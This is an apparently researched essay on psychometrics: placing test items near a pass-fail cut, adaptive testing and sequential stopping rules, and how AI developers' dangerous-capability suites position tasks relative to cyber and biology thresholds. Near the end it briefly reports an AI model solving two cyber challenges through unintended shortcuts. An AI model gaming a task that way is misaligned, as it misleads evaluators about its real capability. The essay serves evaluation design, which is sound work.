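When items have a discrimination of 1, spreading them within a logit of the cut requires only three extra items, so a designer doesn't need to place them exactly at the cut. The approximation aW/4 fails here because, for a width of 2, it gives a ratio of 0.5, which would make the spread test better than the peaked one. More discriminating items need more careful placement, since the same two-logit spread requires 13 extra items when the discrimination is 2.

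A spread-out test needs far more items to match the peaked test when the cut is off-centre. With the cut at the top end of an eight-logit spread, it needs 160 items if a = 1 and 320 if a = 2. With the cut two logits further up, it needs about 670 and about 8,900 respectively. Medical licensing exams, which are long for the field, have at most 300 items, according to Lahner and colleagues. Extending such a test in its existing proportions is impractical, but adding forty items at the right difficulty would make it precise enough at the cut.

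Wright and Douglas were designing tests for people of uncertain ability, and they recommended spreading the item difficulties over a range four times the standard deviation of that uncertainty. If the target is a point known exactly, such as a cut score, their rule gives a range of zero.

### Which items should go at the cut

Items in real pools vary in discrimination. Suppose a designer has twenty items with a discrimination of 2 and twenty with a discrimination of 1, and must place half of the forty at the cut and half two logits away. If the more discriminating items are at the cut, the information there is 22.1 and the standard error is 0.21 logits. If the less discriminating items are there instead, the information is 6.4 and the standard error is 0.39 logits. The first test has more than three times as much information at the cut as the second, although both have the same discriminations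 and the same set of difficulties.

Lam (2012), in *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Item Parameters on IRT Information*, found the same dependence using item properties from two American school tests, a 39-item mathematics test and a 42-item English test. More discriminating items reduced both wrong passes and wrong fails at the cut scores. They also generally raised information, but sometimes lowered it at the extremes of the scale. Good items helped less when their difficulty matched neither the test-takers' ability nor the cuts.

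Lam also found that a mismatch in difficulty did less harm when the test was too easy than when it was too hard. Guessing is a likely reason, since both tests included multiple-choice items and guessing reduces precision most on items that are too hard.

Items with several score categories also tended to give more information than items marked right or wrong, and the amount they could give rose with the number of categories. Partial credit is therefore another way to gain precision without lengthening a test.

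Practitioners give certification boards much the same advice. Measurement Research Associates' *Targeting Multiple Choice Examinations for Accurate Outcomes* says an exam with acceptable reliability can probably still be improved near its cut score, and recommends including more items of that difficulty. The consultancy calls this test targeting.

Emons and Sijtsma hypothesized that on short scales the region of unacceptable uncertainty covers a large part of the scale, even when highly discriminating items are placed at the cut. The formula supports this to a degree. Ten items with a discrimination of 2, all at the cut, have a total information of 10 there. Anyone within 0.63 logits of the cut then has less than a 97.7% chance of being classified correctly. That band is 1.3 logits wide, and it would be twice as wide if the items had a discrimination of 1.

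### What a peaked test gives up

Concentrating a test's precision at the cut reduces its precision elsewhere. Weiss simulated a 50-item peaked test given to people clustered 1.8 standard deviations above its peak. Their converted scores averaged about 0.50 too high and varied almost six times as much as their real abilities. Rankings of the group, or estimates of its progress, based on those scores would have been mostly noise.

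When the cut is at the peak, the same errors rarely change a pass-or-fail decision, because these people belong above the cut and an overestimate only moves them further above it. On the forty-item peaked test with a discrimination of 1, the cut is at 20 marks, and someone three logits above it would score 38 on average, with a standard error of 1.3. The test gives a poor estimate of how far above the cut that person is, but it will almost certainly pass them.

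Placing the most discriminating items at the cut is therefore a good trade when people need only the verdict and the cut is settled. It is a worse trade when the cut may move or when there are several cuts.

### Building a test to a target

Test builders apply the principle by setting a target information curve, which specifies how much information the test should provide at each ability level. They then select items from a calibrated pool until the sum of the items' information curves approximates the target. *Effects of Test Length and Sample Size on the Estimates of Precision* (Cook and Hambleton, 1979) describes this method. For a test with one cut, the target curve peaks at the cut.

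The closer to the cut the verdicts need to be reliable, the higher the peak in test information must be. For verdicts to be 97.7% accurate half a logit from the cut, a test needs 64 items with a discrimination of 1, but only 29 with a discrimination of 1.5.

If length is the only constraint, selection is simple. The builder ranks the items in the pool by their information at the cut and takes them from the top until the total reaches the target. If a blueprint also fixes the number of items in each topic, the builder ranks items within topics. Selection is harder when constraints overlap. An exam may need set numbers of items by both topic and format, a limit on reading time, and a ban on pairs of items in which one gives away the answer to the other. A choice that satisfies one constraint may violate another, and there are about 10⁵⁵ ways to choose 40 items from a pool of 400.

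Automated test assembly treats this as an optimization problem. Each item i has a variable xᵢ, equal to 1 if the item goes into the test and 0 if it does not. The computer looks for the values that

maximize Σ xᵢIᵢ(cut), subject to Σ xᵢ = 40

where Iᵢ(cut) is the item's information at the cut. Every other requirement becomes another equation or inequality. For ten items on pharmacology, the variables of the pharmacology items must add up to 10. To keep items 7 and 31 apart, x₇ + x₃₁ must be no more than 1. A solver can then find the most informative test that meets all the requirements, or establish that the pool contains no such test.

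The theory came well before the software. Birnbaum described how to use information in test design in 1968, and Lord developed the idea in a 1980 book. In 1983, Hambleton and de Gruijter applied it to mastery tests, which need high information at only one ability level. Theunissen expressed item selection as a problem with zero-or-one variables in 1985, and van der Linden and others extended the approach to handle practical constraints.

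Many builders of mastery tests preferred items whose pass rate rose most between a test before teaching and one after it, an index Cox and Vargas introduced in 1966. *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation* objected that this index depends on the particular group tested and requires two test administrations. It proposed judging each item by its information at the mastery score instead.

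Tests that must measure well across a range need information targets at more than one point. *The Sample Strategy of a Test Information Function in Computerized Test Design* (1991) reports that, under the Rasch model, setting minimum information values at about five points is typically enough to prevent serious dips between them. A single-cut test can use the same method with three points, one at the cut and one on each side.

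The precision calculated for such a test can be trusted only if the items' properties were estimated well. Cook and Hambleton simulated tests of 10, 20 and 80 items, estimated the item properties from 50, 200 or 1,000 test-takers, and repeated each simulation three times to see how much the calculated standard errors changed. Stability improved most when the sample grew from 50 to 200 test-takers and when the test grew from 10 to 20 items. They described a sample of 50 as considerably smaller than anyone should use in practice. An algorithm that picks the items with the highest estimated discrimination also tends to pick items whose estimates are too high by chance.

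Reusing the same items also creates a security problem. Computerized classification tests that always select the most informative items at the cut repeatedly draw on the same part of the pool. *Item Overexposure in Computerized Classification Tests Using Sequential Item Selection* (Huebner, 2012) explains how this overexposes a significant number of items and compares three methods of capping how often each item appears. Any such cap makes the test use some less informative items. For AI models, the risk is that the tasks enter the training data, which is why OpenAI wrote new tasks to test Astra.

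### Does more information at the cut always mean fewer wrong verdicts?

Information at the cut helps a test classify people correctly, but more information there does not always produce more correct classifications. Wyse and Babcock raised this issue in a 2016 paper that later researchers have built on. For example, *Examining Alignment of Classification Quality to High-Stakes Test Decisions in Florida* (Tolentino and Huggins-Manley, 2019) applied a method from that paper to check whether the state's high-stakes cuts lie where its tests classify students well.

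Huang, Chen and Zhang tested the principle by simulation in *Classification Accuracy and Consistency Under Different Maximum Information Locations*. According to their slides on the study, they drew tests of 20, 50, 70 and 100 items from a simulated pool of 1,000 multiple-choice items with a guessing parameter of 0.25. The cut was at an ability of 0.58. One group of 5,000 simulated test-takers averaged 0.91 above the cut, and another averaged 0.91 below it. The researchers moved the point of maximum information along the ability scale from −2 to 2 and calculated how often the verdicts would be correct and how often two sittings would give the same verdict.

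Under one of the two methods of calculation, it was sometimes better to maximize information near the group's average ability than at the cut. This was true when the test was short, with 20 or 50 items, and the items were relatively discriminating. The advantage shrank as the tests became longer. Under the other method, where information was maximized made little difference in any of the conditions.

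The Rudner method, which favoured the group average, assumes that a person's estimated ability follows a bell curve around their true ability, with a standard error taken from the test information at that ability. It then calculates how much of the curve lies on the wrong side of the cut. Information near the average reduced the standard errors of more people, because almost nobody in either group was exactly at the cut. Extra information at the cut alone prevents no errors, because greater precision doesn't make someone exactly at the cut less likely to be misclassified.

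The same logic may explain a result in *Setting a Target Test Information Function for Assembly of IRT-Based Classification Tests* (Kato, 2012). An earlier version of Kato's method for deriving targets from the risk of misclassification had produced curves with two peaks, which Kato judged not very useful.

The other method, named after Lee, calculates the probability of every possible total score at a given ability and adds up the probabilities of the scores on the wrong side of the cut. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a test has 21 items, each with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, and a test-taker is one logit above the cut.

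| Chance of a wrong fail | Bell curve around ability (Rudner) | Exact count of marks (Lee) |
|---|---|---|
| All items at the cut | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| All items at the test-taker's ability | 1.1% | 1.3% |

The exact count slightly favors leaving the items at the cut, whereas the bell curve suggests that moving them to the test-taker's own level would nearly halve the errors. On a test this short, the bell curve poorly describes errors large enough to reach the cut, so part of the apparent benefit of moving the items comes from the approximation. The example leaves out guessing, which Huang and colleagues included, and cannot rule out a real benefit in their conditions. It does suggest that their second result, which showed little difference between locations, deserves at least as much weight as the first.

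Overall classification accuracy is also a flawed measure of the gain. Like the 96% consistency of the physics exam that Nelson described, it can be high merely because nearly everybody is on the same side of the cut. In *Challenging the norm*, Schauber and Homer analysed 52,500 synthetic exams generated from real ones and found that accuracy varied with the location of the cut, while reliability did not. Where 5% of candidates or fewer failed, 50 items gave an average accuracy of 95%, about what passing everybody would achieve.

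Test-takers are much harder to classify accurately when they are close to the cut. In the simulations of *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, accuracy rose rapidly with the number of items when test-takers were evenly distributed, but substantially more slowly when they clustered around the cut.

A developer testing one AI model has no group average around which to choose items. The closest substitute is a prior estimate of the model's ability. If that estimate is far from the threshold, even a modest test will usually show which side of the threshold the model is on. Classification is harder when the model is close to the threshold, but then choosing items at the cut or at the model's ability level gives almost the same test. A related choice is whether an adaptive test should select items near the cut or near its running estimate of ability.

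### The cost in content coverage

Difficulty and subject matter are usually related. On a nursing exam, for example, most hygiene questions may be easy and most questions on drug interactions hard. If the cut lies among the harder items, an algorithm that only maximizes information there will select many questions on drug interactions and almost none on hygiene. The score would be precise but would no longer measure fitness to practise nursing.

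Licensing boards cannot let item statistics alone decide what an exam covers. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, explain that boards base an exam's content on a practice analysis, typically a survey of practitioners about the tasks they perform and the knowledge those tasks require. For licensing, the analysis concentrates on what affects public health, safety and welfare. Boards should repeat it regularly, for example every seven to ten years, and could face significant legal consequences if their exams don't match actual practice. Lam also cautions item writers that the information function is only a statistical tool and that content balance and validity matter too.

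Following a blueprint usually reduces precision moderately. Suppose a forty-item test must include ten items on a topic whose questions all lie two logits below the cut, while the other thirty lie at the cut. With a discrimination of 1, the information at the cut falls from 10 to 8.5 and the standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.34 logits. Seven more items at the cut would more than restore the lost information. Even if the ten easy items gave no information, the standard error would rise only to 0.37.

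A better solution is to write items with difficulty near the cut in every topic, though this takes more work than selecting from an existing pool and may not be possible in some topics. Designers of capability suites face the same choice. If a threshold describes a complete cyberattack, and the only available tasks near it in difficulty involve writing exploits, a suite of those tasks could misjudge a model that writes excellent exploits but cannot navigate a network.

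## Should an adaptive test pick items at the cut or at the test-taker's estimated level?

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the answers so far, whereas a conventional test gives everyone the same items. The adaptive test can therefore skip items that the test-taker would almost certainly pass or fail. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual algorithm. The computer starts from a neutral estimate of ability and gives an item of about that difficulty. After each answer, it updates the estimate, calculates how much information each unused item would give at the new estimate, and gives one of the most informative. The test ends when the standard error falls below a target or the test reaches its maximum length.

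Suppose abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one logit, and every item has a discrimination of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. A correct answer raises the estimate (the most probable ability) to 0.40, so the next item has a difficulty of 0.40. A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.74. If the test-taker then fails an item of difficulty 0.74, the estimate drops to 0.45.

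This loop is designed to estimate ability. If the test only has to decide between pass and fail, the computer could instead choose the items that are most informative at the cut. Everyone would then get the same items in the same order, and only the length of the test would vary.

Estimating a test-taker's ability and deciding which side of the cut they fall on can require different items. For a test-taker two logits above the cut, an item at their own level gives more than twice as much information about their ability as an item at the cut. For a verdict, however, the better item is the one whose answer more strongly separates people above the cut from people below it.

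### The sequential probability ratio test

The standard way to measure that kind of evidence is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011), in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe its use in pass-or-fail exams. The designer picks two abilities, θ₋ just below the cut and θ₊ just above it. Between them lies the indifference region, where neither verdict would be a serious mistake. After each answer the computer calculates how probable all the answers so far would be at each of the two abilities, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

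log-likelihood ratio = ln(L(θ₊)/L(θ₋))

A positive log ratio favours a pass, and a negative one favours a fail. Let α be the acceptable chance of passing someone at θ₋, and β the acceptable chance of failing someone at θ₊. The test stops with a pass when the log ratio reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and with a fail when it drops to −ln((1 − α)/β). If both error rates are 5%, the test continues while the log ratio is between −2.94 and 2.94.

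Suppose the cut is at 0, the two abilities θ₋ and θ₊ are half a logit below and above it, and the items have a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. A test-taker at θ₊ answers an item at the cut correctly 62% of the time, and one at θ₋ does so 38% of the time. Each correct answer adds ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.5, to the log-likelihood ratio, and each wrong answer subtracts 0.5. A test-taker passes when their correct answers exceed their wrong answers by six.

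A correct answer to an item two logits above the cut adds 0.88, because people near the cut rarely answer it correctly, while a wrong answer subtracts only 0.12. The table compares three item difficulties for the test-taker whose ability is two logits above the cut.

| Difficulty of the items (logits above the cut) | Information about ability | Average evidence for a pass, per item | Average number of items before a verdict |
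|---|---|---|---|
| 0, at the cut | 0.10 | 0.38 | 7.9 |
| 1, halfway | 0.20 | 0.46 | 7.3 |
| 2, at the test-taker's level | 0.25 | 0.38 | 8.8 |

Items at the cut and items at the test-taker's level give the same evidence on average. In this example, an item's average evidence equals the test-taker's chance of passing it minus the average chance across the indifference region. That difference is 38 percentage points both for items at the cut (88% minus 50%) and for items at the test-taker's level (50% minus 12%). It is largest, at 46 points (73% minus 27%), for items halfway between the two. A test with items at the cut still finishes slightly sooner than one with items at the test-taker's level, because items at the test-taker's level change the total evidence in larger jumps, which tend to overshoot the bound.

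Picking items at the cut has a larger advantage when test-takers can guess, because guessing weakens the evidence most on items that are hard for people near the cut. With a guessing parameter of 0.25, an item at the cut gives this test-taker an average of 0.22 towards a pass, compared with 0.10 for an item at their own level. Dividing the bound by these figures gives rough test lengths of 13 and 30 items. Someone two logits below the cut needs slightly fewer items at their own level (about 11) than at the cut (about 13).

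The table also treats the test-taker's ability as known, but in a real test it has to be estimated. Early estimates are often wrong by a logit or more, so a rule that picks items at the estimated level may choose several that are far from both the cut and the test-taker's true level. Picking items at the cut avoids this problem.

### What simulations found

Spray and Reckase, whose work in the 1990s helped establish the SPRT in testing, suggested choosing items at the cut rather than at the estimate when using it, according to Bartroff and colleagues. In Eggen's simulations, published in 1999, both rules performed worse in some settings than a third, which chooses items by Kullback–Leibler information, a measure of how well an item distinguishes two specified abilities. Thompson's *Item Selection in Computerized Classification Testing* (2009) found that selection at the cut is not always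 the most efficient option and that the best choice depends on how the test stops. For example, some tests stop when a confidence interval around the estimated ability no longer contains the cut. Items at the estimate shrink that interval fastest, so they suit this stopping rule better than they suit the SPRT.

The stopping rule can matter more than the choice of items. Bartroff and colleagues compared stopping rules while always choosing items at the test-taker's estimated level. They used the properties of 1,136 real items from a testing company, a real cut at −1.32, and indifference limits 0.25 either side of it. They capped each test at 50 items and simulated 10,000 tests at each of 11 ability levels.

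With a cap of 50 items, the SPRT could not control both error rates, because the region between θ₋ and θ₊ was too narrow. With bounds set for 5% errors, the test failed 16% of the test-takers at θ₊, because many tests reached the cap without a verdict and the computer then chose the likelier side. Requiring stronger evidence to fail someone at the cap lowered this to 5%, but raised the share of test-takers at θ₋ who passed from 17% to 40%.

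Their preferred alternative, a modified Haybittle–Peto test, replaces one of the two fixed abilities with the ability that best fits the answers so far. A very able test-taker's answers therefore count as evidence of high ability, not merely of an ability closer to θ₊ than to θ₋. With the rate of wrong fails at θ₊ held at 5%, the modified test needed an average of 12.6 items for someone 0.82 above the cut, while the SPRT needed 27.6. For someone exactly at the cut, the modified test needed 32.4 items and the SPRT needed 46.6.

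A second simulation added practical constraints. No item could go to more than a quarter of test-takers, and three content categories had to appear in fixed proportions. To satisfy these limits, the researchers first drew a small pool for each test-taker from the items most informative at the cut. The average test length for the person 0.82 above the cut rose from 12.6 to 17.6 items.

### A direct comparison on science items

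*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) compared the selection rules under a common stopping rule. The study simulated adaptive tests using 268 right-or-wrong items from the science assessment for 13- and 14-year-olds in the 2019 National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of school achievement. Most of the items allow for guessing. The study ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of ability, selection rule and permitted error rate.

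One of the rules picked items at the cut nearest the current ability estimate, another at the estimate itself, and a third at random. A fourth, named after the statistician Herman Chernoff, picked the items that best separate the estimated ability from whichever abilities on the other side of a cut are hardest to rule out. It generalizes the compromise in the middle row of the table above. In the main comparison, a test could repeat items, and the simulation treated each answer as new evidence.

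With a single cut between "Proficient" and everything below, selection at the cut did very well for students just above or below it, because the most informative item at the cut was also the best possible item for them. Chernoff's rule was slightly less efficient because of wrong estimates early in the test. Selection at the cut produced tests 1.5% to 6.2% longer than the theoretical minimum for its error rate, and Chernoff's rule produced tests 8% to 15% longer than the minimum for its own.

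The result reversed for test-takers far below the cut. At the four lowest abilities, the item at the cut supplied evidence at only 28% to 45% of the best attainable rate, and picking items at the estimated level came closer to that rate. This agrees with the calculation for weak test-takers who can guess. The practical loss is modest because students that far from the cut are easy to classify.

Selecting items at the cut worked less well on a test with two cuts, which had to place students below "Basic", at "Basic", or at "Proficient" and above. Students at the Basic level but close to the Proficient cut got mostly items for the Proficient cut, which were poor at ruling out that they were below Basic. Their tests were 5.6 to 25.7 items longer than under Chernoff's rule. For this group, tests exceeded the theoretical minimum length by 70% to 74% with selection at the cut, 36% to 45% with selection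 at the estimate, and 25% to 31% with Chernoff's rule. For Basic students a little lower on the scale, selection at the estimate came closest to the minimum in nine of ten configurations.

Near a cut, random selection needed roughly four to six times as many answers as the best mix of items to collect the same evidence. Choosing informative items at all therefore mattered much more than whether they were chosen at the cut or at the test-taker's estimated level.

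No selection rule can compensate for a shortage of items near the cut. The bank had 268 items, but near the cuts only 6 to 27 of them were at least half as informative as the best one. In a version that could use each item only once, as a real exam must, between 238 and 681 of every 2,000 tests went through the entire bank without reaching a verdict when the permitted error rate was 1%. The computer then had to decide anyway, and those decisions were right 90% to 97% of the time.

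### The nursing exam follows the estimate

The NCLEX-RN, the US licensing exam for registered nurses, is among the best-known adaptive pass-or-fail tests. It uses the Rasch model and selects items at the candidate's estimated level, aiming for about a 50% chance of a correct answer while still meeting a content plan. The stopping rule instead depends on the cut, ending the exam once the candidate can be placed above or below the passing standard with 95% certainty. A candidate who reaches the maximum length passes if the final estimate is above the standard.

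The version introduced in 2023 has 85 to 150 items, including 15 unscored trial items. If the 70 scored items of the shortest exam were all right-or-wrong items matched in difficulty to the candidate's level, they would give 17.5 units of information and a standard error of 0.24 logits. The exam could then pass or fail, with one-sided 95% confidence, anyone whose estimated level is about 0.4 logits or more from the standard.

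Picking items at the test-taker's estimated level makes the exam only slightly less efficient than picking them at the cut. Candidates who take long tests are close to the cut, where both rules pick similar items, and those far from it mostly finish at the minimum length anyway. Picking items at the estimated level also reduces the item overexposure caused by picking them at the cut.

### Adaptive tests of language models

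Researchers have recently applied the same loop to AI models, mainly to make benchmarks cheaper. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated item properties for six general benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. They then tested successive training checkpoints of six other models, always choosing the item that was most informative at the checkpoint's estimated ability. To judge validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same kind of ability. With ten items, predictions from the adaptive method were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for the plain score on ten random items. With 500 items, the errors were much closer, at 8.3 and 9.1 places.

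Much of the improvement in rank came from the scoring, since item response theory cut the error from 20.0 to 14.1 even with random items. Adaptive selection had a larger effect on noise. Fluctuation between checkpoints was 29.0 for the plain score on ten random items, 18.2 with item response theory scoring and 10.7 with adaptive selection as well.

Li and colleagues worked with more than 3,000 models and let the test length vary. With a target standard error of 0.1, their method stopped after an average of 41 items on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference with 5,600 usable items. Its estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard error of 0.1, the average difference would be about 0.08. The calculated standard error was therefore too low on this benchmark,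 which would matter a great deal for a model near a threshold. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the average difference was 0.064, in line with the target.

The method was also less accurate on newer models. On a benchmark of science questions, Li and colleagues estimated item properties from models released before May 2024 and then tested later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

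In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) extended the approach of Hofmann and colleagues to six safety benchmarks. They measured how many items the method needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items needed by adaptive selection | Correlation from the same number of random items |
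|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (policy violations) | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (adversarial dialogues) | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP, biology part (hazardous knowledge) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (harmful requests) | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench (multiple-choice safety questions) | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |

The adaptive method reduced the number of items needed on AIR-Bench by 99.9%, but on HarmBench random selection did slightly better. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had reached only 0.82 when the researchers stopped at 3,000.

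Only the biology part of WMDP is close to a test of dangerous capability, and the advantage over random selection was small there. Most of the other benchmarks measure whether a model refuses or behaves safely, rather than what it can do. More importantly, even a nearly perfect ranking may not show which models are above a threshold. Ten models of widely different ability are easy to put in order, and the correlation barely changes if two close neighbours are swapped. But if the threshold lies between those two, the wrong model gets the stronger safeguards.

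### If the aim were a verdict at a threshold

Using an adaptive test for a threshold decision would first change the rule for when the test stops. A fixed target for the standard error is the same however far a model is from the threshold, so the test stops too early for models near the threshold and later than necessary for models far from it. With a target of 0.3 logits, a model 0.2 logits from the threshold is classified correctly only about 75% of the time. A model two logits away can be classified with 97.7% confidence at a standard error of 1, which requires about an eleventh of the information needed for a standard error of 0.3.

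Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, have already linked stopping to a decision, although theirs is a comparison between models. Their method stops testing a pair once it is confident which of the two is better, and concentrates further items on pairs that remain uncertain. On five text-generation tasks, this used about 2% of the items, and 99% of the orderings it was confident about were correct. Compared with adaptive tests of fixed length, the stopping rule saved 32% of items. The probability that model i is better than model j is

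P(θᵢ > θⱼ) = Φ((θ̂ᵢ − θ̂ⱼ)/√(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, θ̂ an estimated ability and SE its standard error. Replacing model j with a threshold turns this into a rule for capability tests. If developers know exactly where the threshold lies on the scale, its standard error is zero. Usually they do not. Suppose a model appears to be 0.8 logits above the threshold, with a standard error of 0.3 for the model and 0.4 for the threshold's location. The combined error is 0.5, and the probability that the model is above the threshold is about 95%. Even a perfect measurement of the model would raise it only to 97.7%.

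The stopping bounds could also reflect that one mistake is worse than the other. A developer might accept a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a model just below the threshold, but only a 1% chance of wrongly clearing one just above it. The SPRT would then flag the model when the log ratio rises to 2.3 and clear it when the log ratio falls to −4.5. With tasks at the threshold and the same indifference region as before, the developer would flag a model once it had five more successes than failures, but clear it only once it had nine more failures than successes.

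When there is only one threshold, the calculations and Balsubramani's results both favour choosing tasks at that threshold. Choosing tasks between the threshold and the model's estimated level might save a little more, but in the worked example the saving was only 0.6 of an item. A suite with one threshold therefore doesn't need adaptive selection. Running a fixed set of tasks at the threshold, in any order, until the evidence reaches a bound gives most of the benefit and lets developers compare models on the same tasks. Adaptive selection is more useful when a framework has several thresholds for one ability, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, because the tasks that best rule out one level may provide little evidence about the other.

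Stopping early saves the most when each task takes a lot of time or labor, for example when a model works for hours or experts grade its output. It saves less time if the developer runs all the tasks at once, since the results then arrive together. Both approaches need enough tasks of known difficulty near the threshold. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items that none of their calibration models solved all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than all the calibration models quickly reaches these items, and the computer then has no basis for choosing among them.

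## Where do dangerous-capability suites place their tasks relative to the threshold?

To place tasks at a threshold, a designer has to know how hard each task is and where the threshold lies on the same scale. AI developers publish some of this information in the system cards and safety reports released with new models. They usually give difficulty as a human skill level or the time an expert needs, and describe the threshold in a sentence about harm. The table covers the main suites in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It also sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment.

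| Suite | Tasks | Difficulty | Level that matters for the decision | Tasks near that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key skills, first set (cyber) | 50 | Up to "hard", for experienced professionals | Google's alert threshold | 12 |
| Key skills, second set (cyber) | 13 | Complete multi-stage attacks | Google's critical level | Unknown |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 41 | Known flaws, with 16 graded steps | OpenAI's Critical level, which involves unknown flaws | None |
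| FrontierCyber (cyber) | 226 | Up to "Elite" | OpenAI's Critical level | Perhaps the 7 Elite tasks |
| Four troubleshooting tests (biology) | 646 | Laboratory problems for PhD-level scientists | Scores set from expert results | Unknown, but the cuts are at 31% to 80% of the marks |
| Research debugging (AI research) | 41 | Hours to days for a researcher | OpenAI's High level | Unknown |
| RE-Bench, reduced version (AI research) | 5 | Several hours for an engineer | Automating a research team's work | None |

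The last column is a judgement based on the suites' descriptions, because neither company publishes task difficulties and thresholds on a common scale. Some suites spread their tasks across a wide range of difficulty, some concentrate them near a threshold, and some have a gap where the threshold may lie.

### Wide spreads

Cybench has one of the widest ranges of difficulty. It is a public set of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which people break into prepared systems to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The fastest human team on each task took between 2 minutes and 24 hours 54 minutes. The longest time is about 750 times the shortest, or about nine and a half doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, about eight would be within a factor of two of a threshold in the middle of the range, but only about four would be that close to a threshold at the top.

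Google's earlier cyber tests also covered a wide range of difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three sets: InterCode-CTF at undergraduate level, an in-house set at graduate level and Hack the Box at professional level. Google DeepMind has since retired its older cyber tests because they added little to its "key skills" benchmark. The tasks in Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) ranged from single capture-the-flag challenges to simulations of complex networks.

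Government testers have added harder tasks as models improved. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. If the tasks had a discrimination of 1 and similar difficulty, that would be a gain of about two logits. The institute later added simulated multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos then completed all of them.

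FrontierCyber's tasks vary widely in difficulty, so the suite can rank models even when it doesn't distinguish them near the threshold. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, ran the suite's 226 challenges on Astra and on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, results that clearly showed which was stronger. But OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks on hardened targets, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, so the difference of 52 came entirely from easier tasks.

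### Tasks concentrated near a decision

OpenAI's biology tests come closer to the design that measurement theory recommends for a single cut. OpenAI gives each of four tests an "indicative threshold" for its High level, which concerns helping novices create known threats. Three of the thresholds are the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. The fourth is the score that the experts' most common answer to each question would earn.

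Astra sometimes refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated an upper limit by counting every refusal as a correct answer. The values in the last column of the table come from applying Lord's binomial formula to the reported scores.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Approximate standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 2.8 |
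| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 4.8 |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 6.3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 4.0 |

Three of the four thresholds are between 31% and 54% of the marks. If a test's questions have similar difficulty and discrimination, and guessing has little effect, information is close to its maximum in that range, and still 86% of it at 31%. A wide spread of difficulties within a test would lower the peak, but the threshold would still be reasonably placed.

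On the virology test, Astra scored almost nine standard errors above the threshold, so a different selection of similar questions would be very unlikely to change the result. The tacit-knowledge result is less clear because it depends on how refusals are scored. Counting them as correct raises the score by 27 points, or more than four standard errors, from well below the threshold to well above it. Adding questions would not resolve this uncertainty, and OpenAI would need to test a version of the model that answers every question.

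TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions may not be independent, because they come from 52 laboratory protocols, with three questions on each. In the extreme case, where a model always gets all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong, the standard error would be about 7 points instead of 4, and the reported score would be only 1.7 standard errors above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain, because OpenAI set it from the results of only 12 experts. In a group that small, the 80th percentile depends mostly on the top three or so scores, so a different 12 experts could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

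To test AI research ability, OpenAI uses 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to fixing 32 of them. OpenAI describes this as below its indicative threshold for High but does not give the threshold in the text. The binomial standard error is about 6.5 points, so the score would be very close to a threshold of 80% but well below one of 95%.

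### A gap between two sets

Google's cyber tests initially included tasks near a decision threshold but ended up with a gap in coverage. The first "key skills" set has 50 challenges, each testing a single step such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google DeepMind concentrated on the 12 hardest, which it considers suitable for experienced professionals. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts concluded that it could probably have solved them properly.

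If the 12 challenges were equally difficult and had a discrimination of 1, a score of 6 would have a standard error of 0.58 logits, and a score of 11 would have a standard error of about 1.04. The error is larger at 11 because the tasks give less information about a model that solves nearly all of them. The set could therefore measure the older models' ability almost twice as precisely as the new one's.

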